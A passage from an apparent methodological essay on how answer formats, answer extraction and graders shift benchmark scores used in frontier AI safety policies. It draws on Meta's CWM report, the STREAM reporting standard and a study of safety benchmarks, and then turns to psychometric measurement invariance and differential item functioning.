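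Scores have more influence earlier in the process, when a company decides which evidence to collect. Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not "push the frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible, but a company judges whether a model is near the frontier partly from benchmark scores, and a model that handles an answer format badly can look much weaker than it is. The company might then skip the trials that would have exposed the mistake, so nobody would correct the score.

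METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, hosts a policy text that makes this dependence explicit. Under the policy, low-cost tests are suitable while a company's models are substantially behind the leading ones. At that stage, one condition for treating a model as safe is that it falls below a "General Capability Threshold". More thorough tests start once the company's models are no longer "pre-frontier".

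At least one company has tied a step in its safety policy directly to a benchmark score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Magic, which builds coding models. In its 2024 policy, Magic committed to bring in a full system of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The score determined whether Magic had to start testing for danger, not whether a model was dangerous. A program grades LiveCodeBench answers by running the model's code, so the choice between letter and cloze scoring doesn't apply. The score still depends on the number of attempts allowed, since a model that gets ten tries at each problem will solve more of them than a model that gets one.

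The fourth view is weakest when applied to a commitment like this. Its defenders can answer that a careful company would notice other signs of ability, such as how well its own staff could work with the model. That answer works for a laboratory with thousands of in-house users, but much less well for a small company with few testers, which is also the most likely to depend on cheap tests.

### A release based on comparing scores

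Meta relied almost entirely on scores to judge the risk of its Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters for writing code and reasoning about it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts the model within the company's "moderate" risk level because the model did not add to the risks from open models already available. *CWM* (2025), the model's technical report, already contains this finding.

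Meta based the finding on automated tests, in which it compared CWM with three released models. These are four of the biology results, in per cent:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, one right option | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one right option | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several right options | BioLP-Bench, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 71.8 | 40.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 71.1 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
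| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 76.5 | 42.2 | 25.0 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 69.5 | 28.7 | 17.7 |

CWM came last on all three multiple-choice tests but second when the models wrote out their answers. On Meta's own BioKnowledge test, it trailed the best model by 7 points when each question had one right option and by 13.5 when questions had several. The questions differ between columns and the margins of error are wide, so the answer format may not explain these differences. Still, a reader who saw only the WMDP-Bio column would think CWM was the weakest of the four models in biology, which the last column doesn't support.

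Meta also had to decide how to score badly formatted replies. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, so Meta used another language model to extract the intended answer. Without that step, both models would probably have scored lower, and CWM's lower score would have made it seem safer than it was.

In this case, though, the conclusion holds. Meta needed only one released model to be at least as capable as CWM, and gpt-oss-120b scored higher than CWM on all nine chemistry and biology results that Meta tabulates. Those results cover questions with one right option, questions with several, and written answers.

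The choice of comparison mattered more than the format. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems in laboratory work, CWM scored 23.8% and human experts 22.0%. Anthropic treats a score at or above the experts' average on its version of that test as notable, so CWM would deserve a closer look by that standard. It passes easily by Meta's standard, which compares it with other open models, because gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. Meta's comparison measures how much a release adds to the existing risk. It can't show that the existing risk is acceptable, and every open model a company releases becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

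### What companies disclose about scoring

Outsiders can only check how much a scoring convention mattered if the company describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Many of its 28 criteria concern the scoring convention. Under them, a company should state the number of items, the answer format, any scoring details readers wouldn't guess, and any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. If a model graded the answers, the company should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model.

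McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability, and whether they chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level troubleshooting in the laboratory, while a higher score would only call for more tests. The company reasons that answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. The same threshold on a test with written answers would not support the same conclusion, because the argument depends partly on multiple choice being the easier format.

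Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they summarize, eight were fully met by at least one report for some test, eight more were partly met, and seven were not met by any report. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for the fourth view, because a company that relies on judgement can always explain afterwards why a high score did not worry it. Unless the company committed beforehand to what would change its conclusion, readers can't tell whether it weighed the evidence carefully or picked a convenient explanation.

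Individual tests did worse than the reports as a whole. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

One of their cases shows how an answer format can hide progress. OpenAI ran an early variant of VCT with one right option per question and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. The test's designers recommend a harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct option. In their tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Someone judging from OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, and companies use this kind of comparison to decide whether a model needs fresh scrutiny. OpenAI did name the format in its report, but only a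 reader who knew the test well would have seen that it mattered.

Comparisons with human experts can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But Reed and colleagues acknowledge that on the virology test, the experts took a version with several right options, while the model took a version with one. When the model gets an easier format than the experts, a score above their average is not good evidence of expert-level skill.

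These reports came out before the standard did, and companies have published many more since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) grades companies' safety frameworks rather than their test reports. It gives Anthropic 72% for transparency, largely because Anthropic is clear about the risks its policy covers and promises to publish summaries of its tests. A company could earn that grade without disclosing how it scored any of its test questions.

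### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance focuses more on how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's capabilities than on which test format they should use. The EU code of practice's duties on elicitation and measurement error apply equally to multiple-choice and written-answer tests, so a company could meet them while testing only whether a model can pick the right answer from a list.

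American guidance bears more directly on the choice of format, and it favours free answers. Gupta and colleagues report that draft guidance on AI misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, calls for evaluations that mimic the way people are expected to use a model. McCaslin and colleagues cite a more specific recommendation from the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, that evaluators move from multiple choice towards formats closer to real misuse.

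McCaslin and colleagues note that written answers are difficult to grade. They also note that some test designers have found written questions easier than multiple-choice questions with several right options, because a model that writes well can make up for gaps in its knowledge. An evaluator who switched to written answers to make a test more realistic could therefore also make it easier to pass.

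## Whether the differences persist in models that write out their answers

Most of the evidence on cloze scoring and normalization comes from base models and small open models. The models that safety frameworks cover usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and outsiders often can't get the probabilities required for cloze scoring. The large gaps between lettered and cloze scores in open-weight models are therefore a poor guide to the models that safety frameworks cover.

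When a model writes out its answer, its score depends instead on how the evaluator extracts the chosen option from the text or, if the question has no options, on how the evaluator grades the answer.

These choices can lead even government testers to different results. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the same model with the same number of worked examples, but got different results. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a post about a study of safety tests, reports that the institutes traced the discrepancy to how their programs read the answers and how many tokens the model could write.

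### Finding the answer in the text

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared three ways of working out which option a model has chosen:

- A program searches the reply for patterns such as "The answer is: C".
- The evaluator uses ordinary lettered scoring, which compares the letters' probabilities before the model has written anything.
- xFinder, a language model trained for the job, reads the reply and names the option.

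They tested eight chat models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 replies and noted which option each reply meant. The table shows how well each method agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column shows how well the readers agreed with each other.

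| Prompt | Pattern search | Letter probabilities | xFinder (8B) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Instruction to reason first | 0.84 | – | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Instruction to use a fixed answer format | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Five worked examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The choice of scoring method hardly matters when the prompt fixes the answer format, but it matters more when the model can write freely. If the four letters are about equally common, a kappa of 0.75 means that the most probable letter differed from the option the model went on to choose in about one reply in five. Letter probabilities may therefore not reflect the answer a user would see, even when an evaluator can get them.

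The effect on average scores was smaller:

| Prompt | Score with pattern search (%) | Score with xFinder (%) | Replies with no matching pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8 | 59.7 | 5.5 |
| Instruction to reason first | 57.6 | 60.3 | 8.2 |
| Instruction to use a fixed answer format | 57.7 | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| Five worked examples | 60.3 | 60.7 | 0.8 |

The two columns differ by at most 3 points in any row, which is small compared with the gaps between cloze and lettered scoring. But they lead to different conclusions about reasoning. With pattern search, models asked to reason first did no better than with a fixed format (57.6% and 57.7%). With xFinder, they did 2.3 points better. On the science and mathematics questions, the gain from reasoning was 1.3 points with pattern search and 3.6 with xFinder. A safety team testing whether more reasoning makes a model more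 capable could miss an improvement because its program can't extract answers from the longer replies.

Among the replies with reasoning, 8.2% matched no pattern, but xFinder raised the score by only 2.7 points, about a third of that, so not every unmatched reply contained a right answer. Some of the others may have hit the 512-token limit before reaching an answer. Today's reasoning models write far more than that, so a tight token limit would lower their scores more.

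Using a model to extract answers introduces different errors. In one reply that Molfese and colleagues examined, the model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers counted such contradictory replies as having no valid answer. The researchers built 1,000 of these replies, and the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of them. It flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 that gave arguments for several options at once.

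When an extractor names an option for a reply that endorses no single one, it inflates the score on a knowledge test if that option is right. A wrong option doesn't change the score, because wrong and invalid answers both score zero. xFinder picked the right option more often than chance would explain. The researchers gave it ambiguous replies that endorsed no single option. With one wording, the larger xFinder model still named an option for 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68% of those options were right. It was apparently answering the questions itself, which adds the extractor's knowledge to the score of the model under test.

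Simple programs can make larger errors. The study behind the post on agentic scaffolding used a pattern that accepted any standalone capital letter, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as the chosen option. One agent framework tended to produce single-letter replies, and another produced long sentences. With the bug, their scores on the same test were 48 points apart, and fixing it cut the gap to 15. The scores had looked normal, and the researcher found the error only by reading the replies.

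### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that formatting changes alone could produce very large swings in a model's score. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found similar swings in GPT-3. Later studies found that no single prompt format was best for every model. If this sensitivity is a property of the models, a standard prompt would make scores repeatable, but they would still depend on an arbitrary choice of format.

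In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of models' measured sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They had GPT-4o write 12 versions of each prompt, varying the instructions, the way of asking for an answer and the labels on the options. They tested four open models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the replies once with a conventional rigid method and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

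On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the prompt when answers were scored by comparing the log-probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. With the model grader, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Rewording a prompt can't change a model's knowledge, so the 25% score probably reflects a failure to put probability on the labels the scoring rule expected.

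Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each prompt and averaged the rank correlations between all pairs of prompts. The table compares the two methods on the same models. The last column gives the share of questions, out of 50 per benchmark, on which people marking one model's answers reached the same verdict for all 12 prompts.

| Benchmark | Rigid method | Rank correlation, rigid | Rank correlation, model grader | Same verdict for all 12 prompts (%) |
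|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenBookQA | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | Program that checks mathematics | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method used probabilities while the model grader marked what the models wrote, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the grader. On NarrativeQA and MATH, both methods marked written answers. The model grader gave much steadier rankings than word overlap on NarrativeQA, but on MATH its rankings were no better than those from a well-built program. The quality of the grader therefore matters more than whether it is a language model.

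The reply to Sclar and colleagues is weaker on hard questions. Hua and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 across all seven models for GPQA Diamond under the model grader, but it is 0.50 among the four open models, so the prompt still changes their order substantially. When people marked Gemma 2's answers on that benchmark, the prompt affected whether the answer was judged correct for 48% of the questions. The average score can still stay steady because some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong.

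For a cut-off on the total score, the average is what has to stay steady. But someone who keeps rewording each question would get right answers to more questions than the average score suggests, though they would also have to recognise which answers are right.

The 12 prompts are also paraphrases of the kind a person might write, so odd spacing or punctuation could still cause differences that the test missed. On ARC-Challenge, however, more than 100 prompts gave much the same result as 12, so the finding doesn't depend on which 12 were used.

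### The same safety questions in two formats

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In one experiment, five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. A program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the open-ended answers.

Three of the tests concern safety. The sycophancy test describes a user with strong opinions and checks whether the model sides with them. BBQ invites the model to rely on a stereotype, often when the right answer is that the text doesn't say. TruthfulQA checks whether the model repeats common misconceptions. The other two tests, MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI, served as controls. These are the results in the October 2026 version of the study, where a higher score means safer or more accurate answers:

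| Test | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models appeared less sycophantic, less biased and less knowledgeable in the open-ended format. A company that switched its tests from multiple choice to open-ended answers could therefore report improvements in sycophancy and bias without changing the model. Only the drop on MMLU is relevant to capability thresholds, because sycophancy and bias are behaviours rather than abilities.

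The February post gave a much larger gap for BBQ, 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The open-ended score was 99.2% both times, but the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% in the later version, most likely because of a correction to how the program read or marked the replies. Such a change made a comparable difference elsewhere in the study. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it chooses, and taking the last valid letter in its replies instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. If the same thing happened here, most of the February gap came from answer extraction rather than format.

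The remaining gaps could still come from the grader, since a lenient one would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically in both formats. The post argued that the two controls made this implausible, because general leniency should have raised their scores too. The October version rightly no longer treats the matter as settled. If removing the options lowers a model's MMLU score by 15 points and a lenient grader raises it by 6, the score still falls by 9, which hides the leniency. The grader also followed separate instructions for each test, so it could be lenient about sycophancy and strict about MMLU.

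The factual control is a weak check for another reason. One of its questions is whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of modern language models. That is a yes-or-no question even without printed options, so removing them changes very little. The test is also small, since the 220 items are split across five tests, an average of 44 each. With so few items, a measured change of −1.0 points doesn't rule out a real change of several points.

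Differences between the models are harder to explain by the grader's leniency. On the sycophancy test, the open-ended format raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus 4.6's by 32.9. GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice and Opus 4.6 came first in open answers. A grader that was equally lenient to every model wouldn't have reversed their order. But a grader may favour one model's style, and it can count a balanced answer that takes no side as resistance to the user's opinion. An audit of 30 open answers on BBQ found no lenient verdicts, but a language model did the audit. A much better test would be to have people mark the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

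Formats can also change by accident when a model works as part of an agent. In the study's map-reduce set-up, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. The separate calls almost never received the answer options, and the average TruthfulQA score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. The post attributed most of the loss on multiple-choice tests to the missing options, because passing them on recovered 40–89% of it in four models. The October version makes a more cautious claim, because passing on the options also changed the prompts for the separate calls, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from missing options and how much from disrupted reasoning.

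### Can one number sum up a model's safety?

The post also argued against combining the study's four safety tests into a single score. These were the three above and a test of whether models refuse the right requests. The argument rests on a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how far the models' average scores reflect stable differences between them:

G = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variance due to stable differences between models, meaning those that would persist on other tests of the same kind and in other agent set-ups. *E* is the variance that arises because a model does better on some tests and set-ups than on others. *G* is 1 if the averages reflect only stable differences and 0 if they reflect none.

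The post reported a G of 0.000 and called separate reporting a "mathematical necessity". The October version gives 0.251, with *V* at about 0.00069, which implies an *E* of about 0.0021. The stable differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in the models' averages. But the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers almost the whole range from useless to very good. With only five models in the calculation, the data can't show whether a combined score is reliable or worthless.

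The estimate also depends heavily on the sycophancy test. Without that test, G is 0.58. Before the researcher removed faulty records, G was 0.00. Most of those records were 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had been mislabelled as Gemini 3 Pro.

### Changing only the grader, or only the format

The cleanest way to measure a grader's effect is to have two graders mark the same replies, as the study did for refusals. An early version of the analysis identified refusals by keyword, and the later one used Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 replies. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For instance, it flagged leaked information in 39.3% of an agent's intermediate steps, while the model grader flagged it in 4.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 agreed on 94.7% of the records they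 both marked, although two models can make the same mistakes.

An evaluator could isolate the effect of format by giving a model the same questions with and without answer options and grading both sets of answers equally reliably. The experiment by Chandak and colleagues on competition mathematics comes close, because a program checked the written answers. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with options, and a lenient or careless grader can't explain that gap, so the format itself must affect the scores of at least some models that write out their answers.

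Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards, and the newer evidence only partly covers current models. The 2026 study includes the reasoning model GPT-5.2, but it ran DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking mode off and left out specialised reasoning models such as o3. It also didn't test knowledge of biological, chemical or cyber weapons. More reasoning won't necessarily make the format matter less, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to check its work against the options.

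## How measurement invariance is defined and tested

If switching from lettered to cloze scoring lowered every model's score by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same, and a safety team could adjust by lowering its cut-off by 15 points. But if the switch lowered one model's score by 5 points and another's by 30, no single correction would be right for both.

A standard answer format is fair to models only if it shifts all their scores alike. The four views of score differences don't settle whether it does, though the claim that formats test different abilities implies that it doesn't. Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has long dealt with the same problem in people, such as whether a test is equally fair to men and women, or to speakers of two languages. Psychometricians have defined measurement invariance and a series of progressively weaker versions of it, and they use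 statistical tests to check whether it holds.

### The definition

The usual reference is Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Let *X* be the observed score, *W* the latent ability that the score is supposed to reflect, and *V* the group a test-taker belongs to. The score is measurement invariant with respect to *V* if

F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*) for all *x*, *w* and *v*

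where F is the probability of scoring *x* or lower. In words, once we know someone's ability, learning their group tells us nothing more about the score they are likely to get. Meredith credits this form of the definition to Mellenbergh (1989).

Meredith expected *V* to stand for attributes such as race, sex or age, but wrote that its precise nature is immaterial, so it can also stand for the answer format. Psychologists already test for invariance across formats. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*, for example, tests whether a questionnaire on tobacco dependence measures the same thing on a screen as on paper.

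Invariance rules out score differences between test-takers of equal ability. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that it makes scores comparable, and that comparable scores may still differ. A strong model should still outscore a weak one on an invariant test.

The definition also covers the whole distribution of scores, so two formats that give the same average score at every level of ability still violate it if one is noisier. A format that lowers every model's score by 15 points also violates it, because a model's score then depends on the format as well as on its ability. This is stricter than our initial requirement, which was only that a format should not favour some models over others.

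Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, restate Meredith's definition for language models and conclude that if a test works differently in two groups, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures is different in the two groups. For answer formats, these explanations roughly match the first two views, that the gap is a procedural error or that the formats test different abilities. A failed invariance test alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

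### Four levels for continuous scores

Psychologists rarely test the full definition. They usually test a simpler model, in which each score is a straight-line function of ability plus noise. Take a model's percentage on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For subject *i* in format *f*, the factor model is

*y*ᵢf = νᵢf + λᵢf η + εᵢf

Here η is the model's latent ability, on a scale where the average model is at 0. The intercept ν is the score expected of that average model. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability, and ε is everything else that affects the score, with a variance of its own. Researchers fit this model to both formats and ask which of these quantities are the same in each. Leitgöb and colleagues summarize the levels and the comparisons that each permits between groups:

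| Level | What must be equal | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which ability | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly ability goes with other things, in unstandardized units |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also average ability |
| Strict | Also the variances of the noise | The same as for scalar |

Suppose a model with ability η has an expected chemistry score of 60 + 10η under letter scoring and 45 + 10η under cloze scoring. The loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, so metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. Every model's expected score is 15 points lower under cloze scoring. Two models one unit of ability apart differ by 10 points in either format, so gaps between models can be compared across formats. Individual scores can't, because an expected score of 60 corresponds to η = 0 under letter scoring and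 η = 1.5 under cloze scoring.

Now suppose the cloze score is 45 + 6η. A weak model at η = −1 drops 11 points, from 50 to 39, while a strong model at η = 2 drops 23, from 80 to 57. Metric invariance has failed, and the change of format now lowers some models' scores much more than others'. For continuous scores, this failure matters most for the opening question.

Researchers test the levels in order. They fit the model with everything free, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the noise variances, and check each time whether the fit gets noticeably worse. Under a common rule, they accept the stricter model if the comparative fit index, which is usually close to 1 for a good model, falls by no more than about 0.01. They often prefer this rule to a significance test because, with enough data, the test rejects almost any exact equality.

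The same people can supply both sets of scores. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* followed a panel for six months. Its stress questionnaire passed the configural, metric and scalar levels but failed the strict level until the researchers let the noise variances of three items differ between occasions. Such a study can also compare answer formats instead of occasions.

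Researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies don't test for it because it doesn't directly affect group comparisons. Meredith, however, was concerned with selection, where an employer or university compares individuals. If scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of being selected. A safety team with a cut-off is in the employer's position because it has to decide about one model rather than the average of many.

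Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, finds a further problem with comparing individuals. Scalar invariance guarantees that equal ability gives equal expected scores. A person who reads a test report needs the reverse, that equal scores imply equal expected ability, and that doesn't follow. For someone with total score *S*, the difference in expected ability between the two groups is

κ(1 − ω₂) + (ω₂ − ω₁)*C*

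where κ is the second group's average ability minus the first group's, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the reliabilities of the total score in each group, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. *C* is the distance of *S* from the first group's average, converted into units of ability. Sočan illustrates this with a ten-item resilience questionnaire. People with more education were 0.342 standard deviations more resilient on average, and the test's reliability was 0.788 for them and 0.840 for people with less. At the less educated group's average score, where *C* is 0, a person with more education is therefore expected to be 0.342 × 0.212, or about 0.07 standard deviations, more resilient than a person with less education and the same score. That is small, and it stays small when reliability is high.

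If the same models take both formats, κ is zero and only the difference in reliability remains. If lettered scoring has a reliability of 0.95 and cloze scoring 0.80, a total that looks two standard deviations above average implies an expected ability of 1.9 under lettered scoring and 1.6 under cloze scoring. Extreme scores, high or low, therefore warrant more scepticism in the noisier format, even if that format is fair on average.

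### Items that are simply right or wrong

Most benchmark items have only two results, and a straight line is a bad description of a probability that can't go below 0 or above 1. Item response models use an S-shaped curve instead. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model of ability θ gets an item right in format *f* is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*f(θ − *b*f)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Giving each format its own *a* and *b* allows the same question to have a different difficulty and discrimination in each. The formula is easier to work with as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The log-odds equal *a*f(θ − *b*f) and are measured in logits.

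An item has differential item functioning, or DIF, if it is easier or harder in one format than in the other for models of equal ability. The DIF is uniform if the gap in the log-odds of a correct answer is the same at every ability, which happens when only the difficulty differs. It is non-uniform if the gap changes with ability, which happens when the discrimination differs. Difficulty corresponds to the intercept in the factor model, and discrimination corresponds to the loading.

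Here is an invented item with a discrimination of 1.5 in both formats. Its difficulty is 0 by letter and 0.8 by cloze.

| Ability | Right by letter (%) | Right by cloze (%) | Odds by letter | Odds by cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 50 | 23 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 82 | 57 | 4.48 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 95 | 86 | 20.1 | 6.05 |

Cloze scoring lowers the probability of a correct answer by 27 percentage points at ability 0 and by 9 at ability 2. On the logit scale, the item is exactly 1.2 logits harder by cloze at every ability (1.5 × 0.8), so the odds of success are always 3.3 times as high by letter. The percentage-point gap shrinks at high ability because both probabilities approach 100%. Unequal percentage-point gaps between strong and weak models therefore don't by themselves show non-uniform DIF.

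The opening example needs a correction for the same reason. If every item in a test behaved like this one, changing the format would shift every model's score by the same amount in logits, but no fixed number of percentage points would convert one score into the other. A lettered score of 50% would correspond to 23% in the other format, and a lettered score of 95% to 86%.

Halving the cloze discrimination to 0.75 while leaving the difficulty at 0.8 makes the gap 0.6 logits at ability 0 and 2.1 at ability 2, so the DIF is non-uniform. The two curves also cross at an ability of −0.8, below which the item is easier by cloze. At −2, a model has an 11% probability of answering correctly by cloze and 5% by letter. GPT-NeoX-20B and the other weak models that did better without letters may be showing a similar crossing, but their lettered scores were so close to chance that other explanations also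 fit.

Guessing complicates the picture. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, uses a three-parameter model in which the chance of success never falls below a floor *g*:

P = *g* + (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 + exp(−1.7*a*(θ − *b*)))

(The 1.7 only rescales *a*.) Guessing among four options puts the floor at about 25%, while the floor for a free answer is near zero. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.5 logits per unit of ability in both formats, and only the floor differs. The odds of success are then 8 times as high with options at ability −2, 1.7 times at ability 0 and 1.35 times at ability 2. A test for non-uniform DIF would flag this item even though the formats differ only in the floor. An evaluator who compares multiple choice with written answers has to allow for the floor before concluding that written answers favour strong models. The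 floor matters less when comparing cloze with lettered scoring, because both choose among the same options.

### Testing one item

The classic procedures compare two groups of test-takers, so we will assume for now that one set of models answers by letter and another by cloze.

The evaluator first chooses anchor items, which are believed to work the same way in both conditions, and uses them to estimate any difference in ability between the two sets of models. Briggs explains in *Differential Item Functioning* that when the anchors come from the test itself, the analyst has to assume that some items are unbiased, because bias of the same size and direction in every item would look exactly like a difference in ability.

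This is a serious problem for comparing answer formats, because changing the format usually affects every item. Suppose every item is 1.2 logits harder in cloze format, and the evaluator matches models by their total score in each format. A model that scores 60% by cloze is then matched with a weaker model that scores 60% by letter. The two have about the same chance of answering any given item correctly, so the test detects no DIF, even though the cloze format lowered every score. Good anchors would be a set of items that all models answer in the same format, such as arithmetic problems with written answers checked by a program. The anchors must also measure the same ability as the rest of the test, which arithmetic might not do for virology.

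Anchors that have DIF themselves make innocent items look biased, so analysts often drop the worst ones and repeat the test.

The evaluator then sorts the models into bands by their score on the anchors. Within a band, models have roughly equal ability, and the more anchors there are, the closer the match. The Mantel-Haenszel test looks at one item and asks whether the odds of answering it correctly are the same in the two groups after this matching, as NAEP's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* describes it. (NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, is the main national survey of what American schoolchildren know.) In each band, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of right and wrong answers by letter, *C* and *D* the same by cloze, and *N* the total. The common odds ratio is

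α = Σ(*AD* ÷ *N*) ÷ Σ(*BC* ÷ *N*)

with both sums running over the bands. Take the invented item, with 100 models per format in a band at ability 0 and another 100 per format at ability 2. The expected counts by letter are 50 right and 50 wrong in the lower band, and 95 and 5 in the upper one. By cloze they are 23 and 77, and 86 and 14. All the bands have the same *N*, so it cancels, and α is (50 × 77 + 95 × 14) ÷ (50 × 23 + 5 × 86), or 3.28. The true ratio is 3.32, and the difference comes from rounding the counts.

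A significance test alone isn't enough. With thousands of test-takers, trivial DIF becomes significant, and a benchmark of 1,000 clean items will produce about 50 false alarms at the 5% level. Testing organizations therefore add a rule about size. They convert α to what they call the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, and NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* sorts items into three categories:

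- A, no DIF: the delta value is not significantly different from 0, or its size is below 1.0.
- C, strong indication of DIF: its size is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.
- B, weak indication: everything else.

In logits, the two limits are about 0.43 and 0.64. The item above has a delta of −2.8, with a standard error of about 0.6, so it is clearly in category C.

If the percentages stay the same but each format has only 11 models in each band instead of 100, or 22 per format, the standard error rises to about 1.9, the delta is no longer significantly different from 0, and the item falls into category A. The item is then classified as having no DIF, despite an odds ratio above 3, only because there are too few models. NAEP's minimum is 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. Few studies of language models come near that, so a finding of no DIF from a couple of dozen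 models is little evidence that DIF is absent.

Mantel-Haenszel also isn't designed to detect non-uniform DIF, as Rogers and Swaminathan (1993) note in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*. It averages the odds ratio over the bands, so an item that is easier under cloze scoring for weak models and under letter scoring for strong ones can appear to have no DIF.

Logistic regression handles both kinds. With *T* for the matching score and *G* equal to 0 for lettered and 1 for cloze scoring, Paek sets out three models for the log-odds of a right answer:

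- M0: β₀ + β₁*T*
- M1: β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*G*
- M2: β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*G* + β₃*TG*

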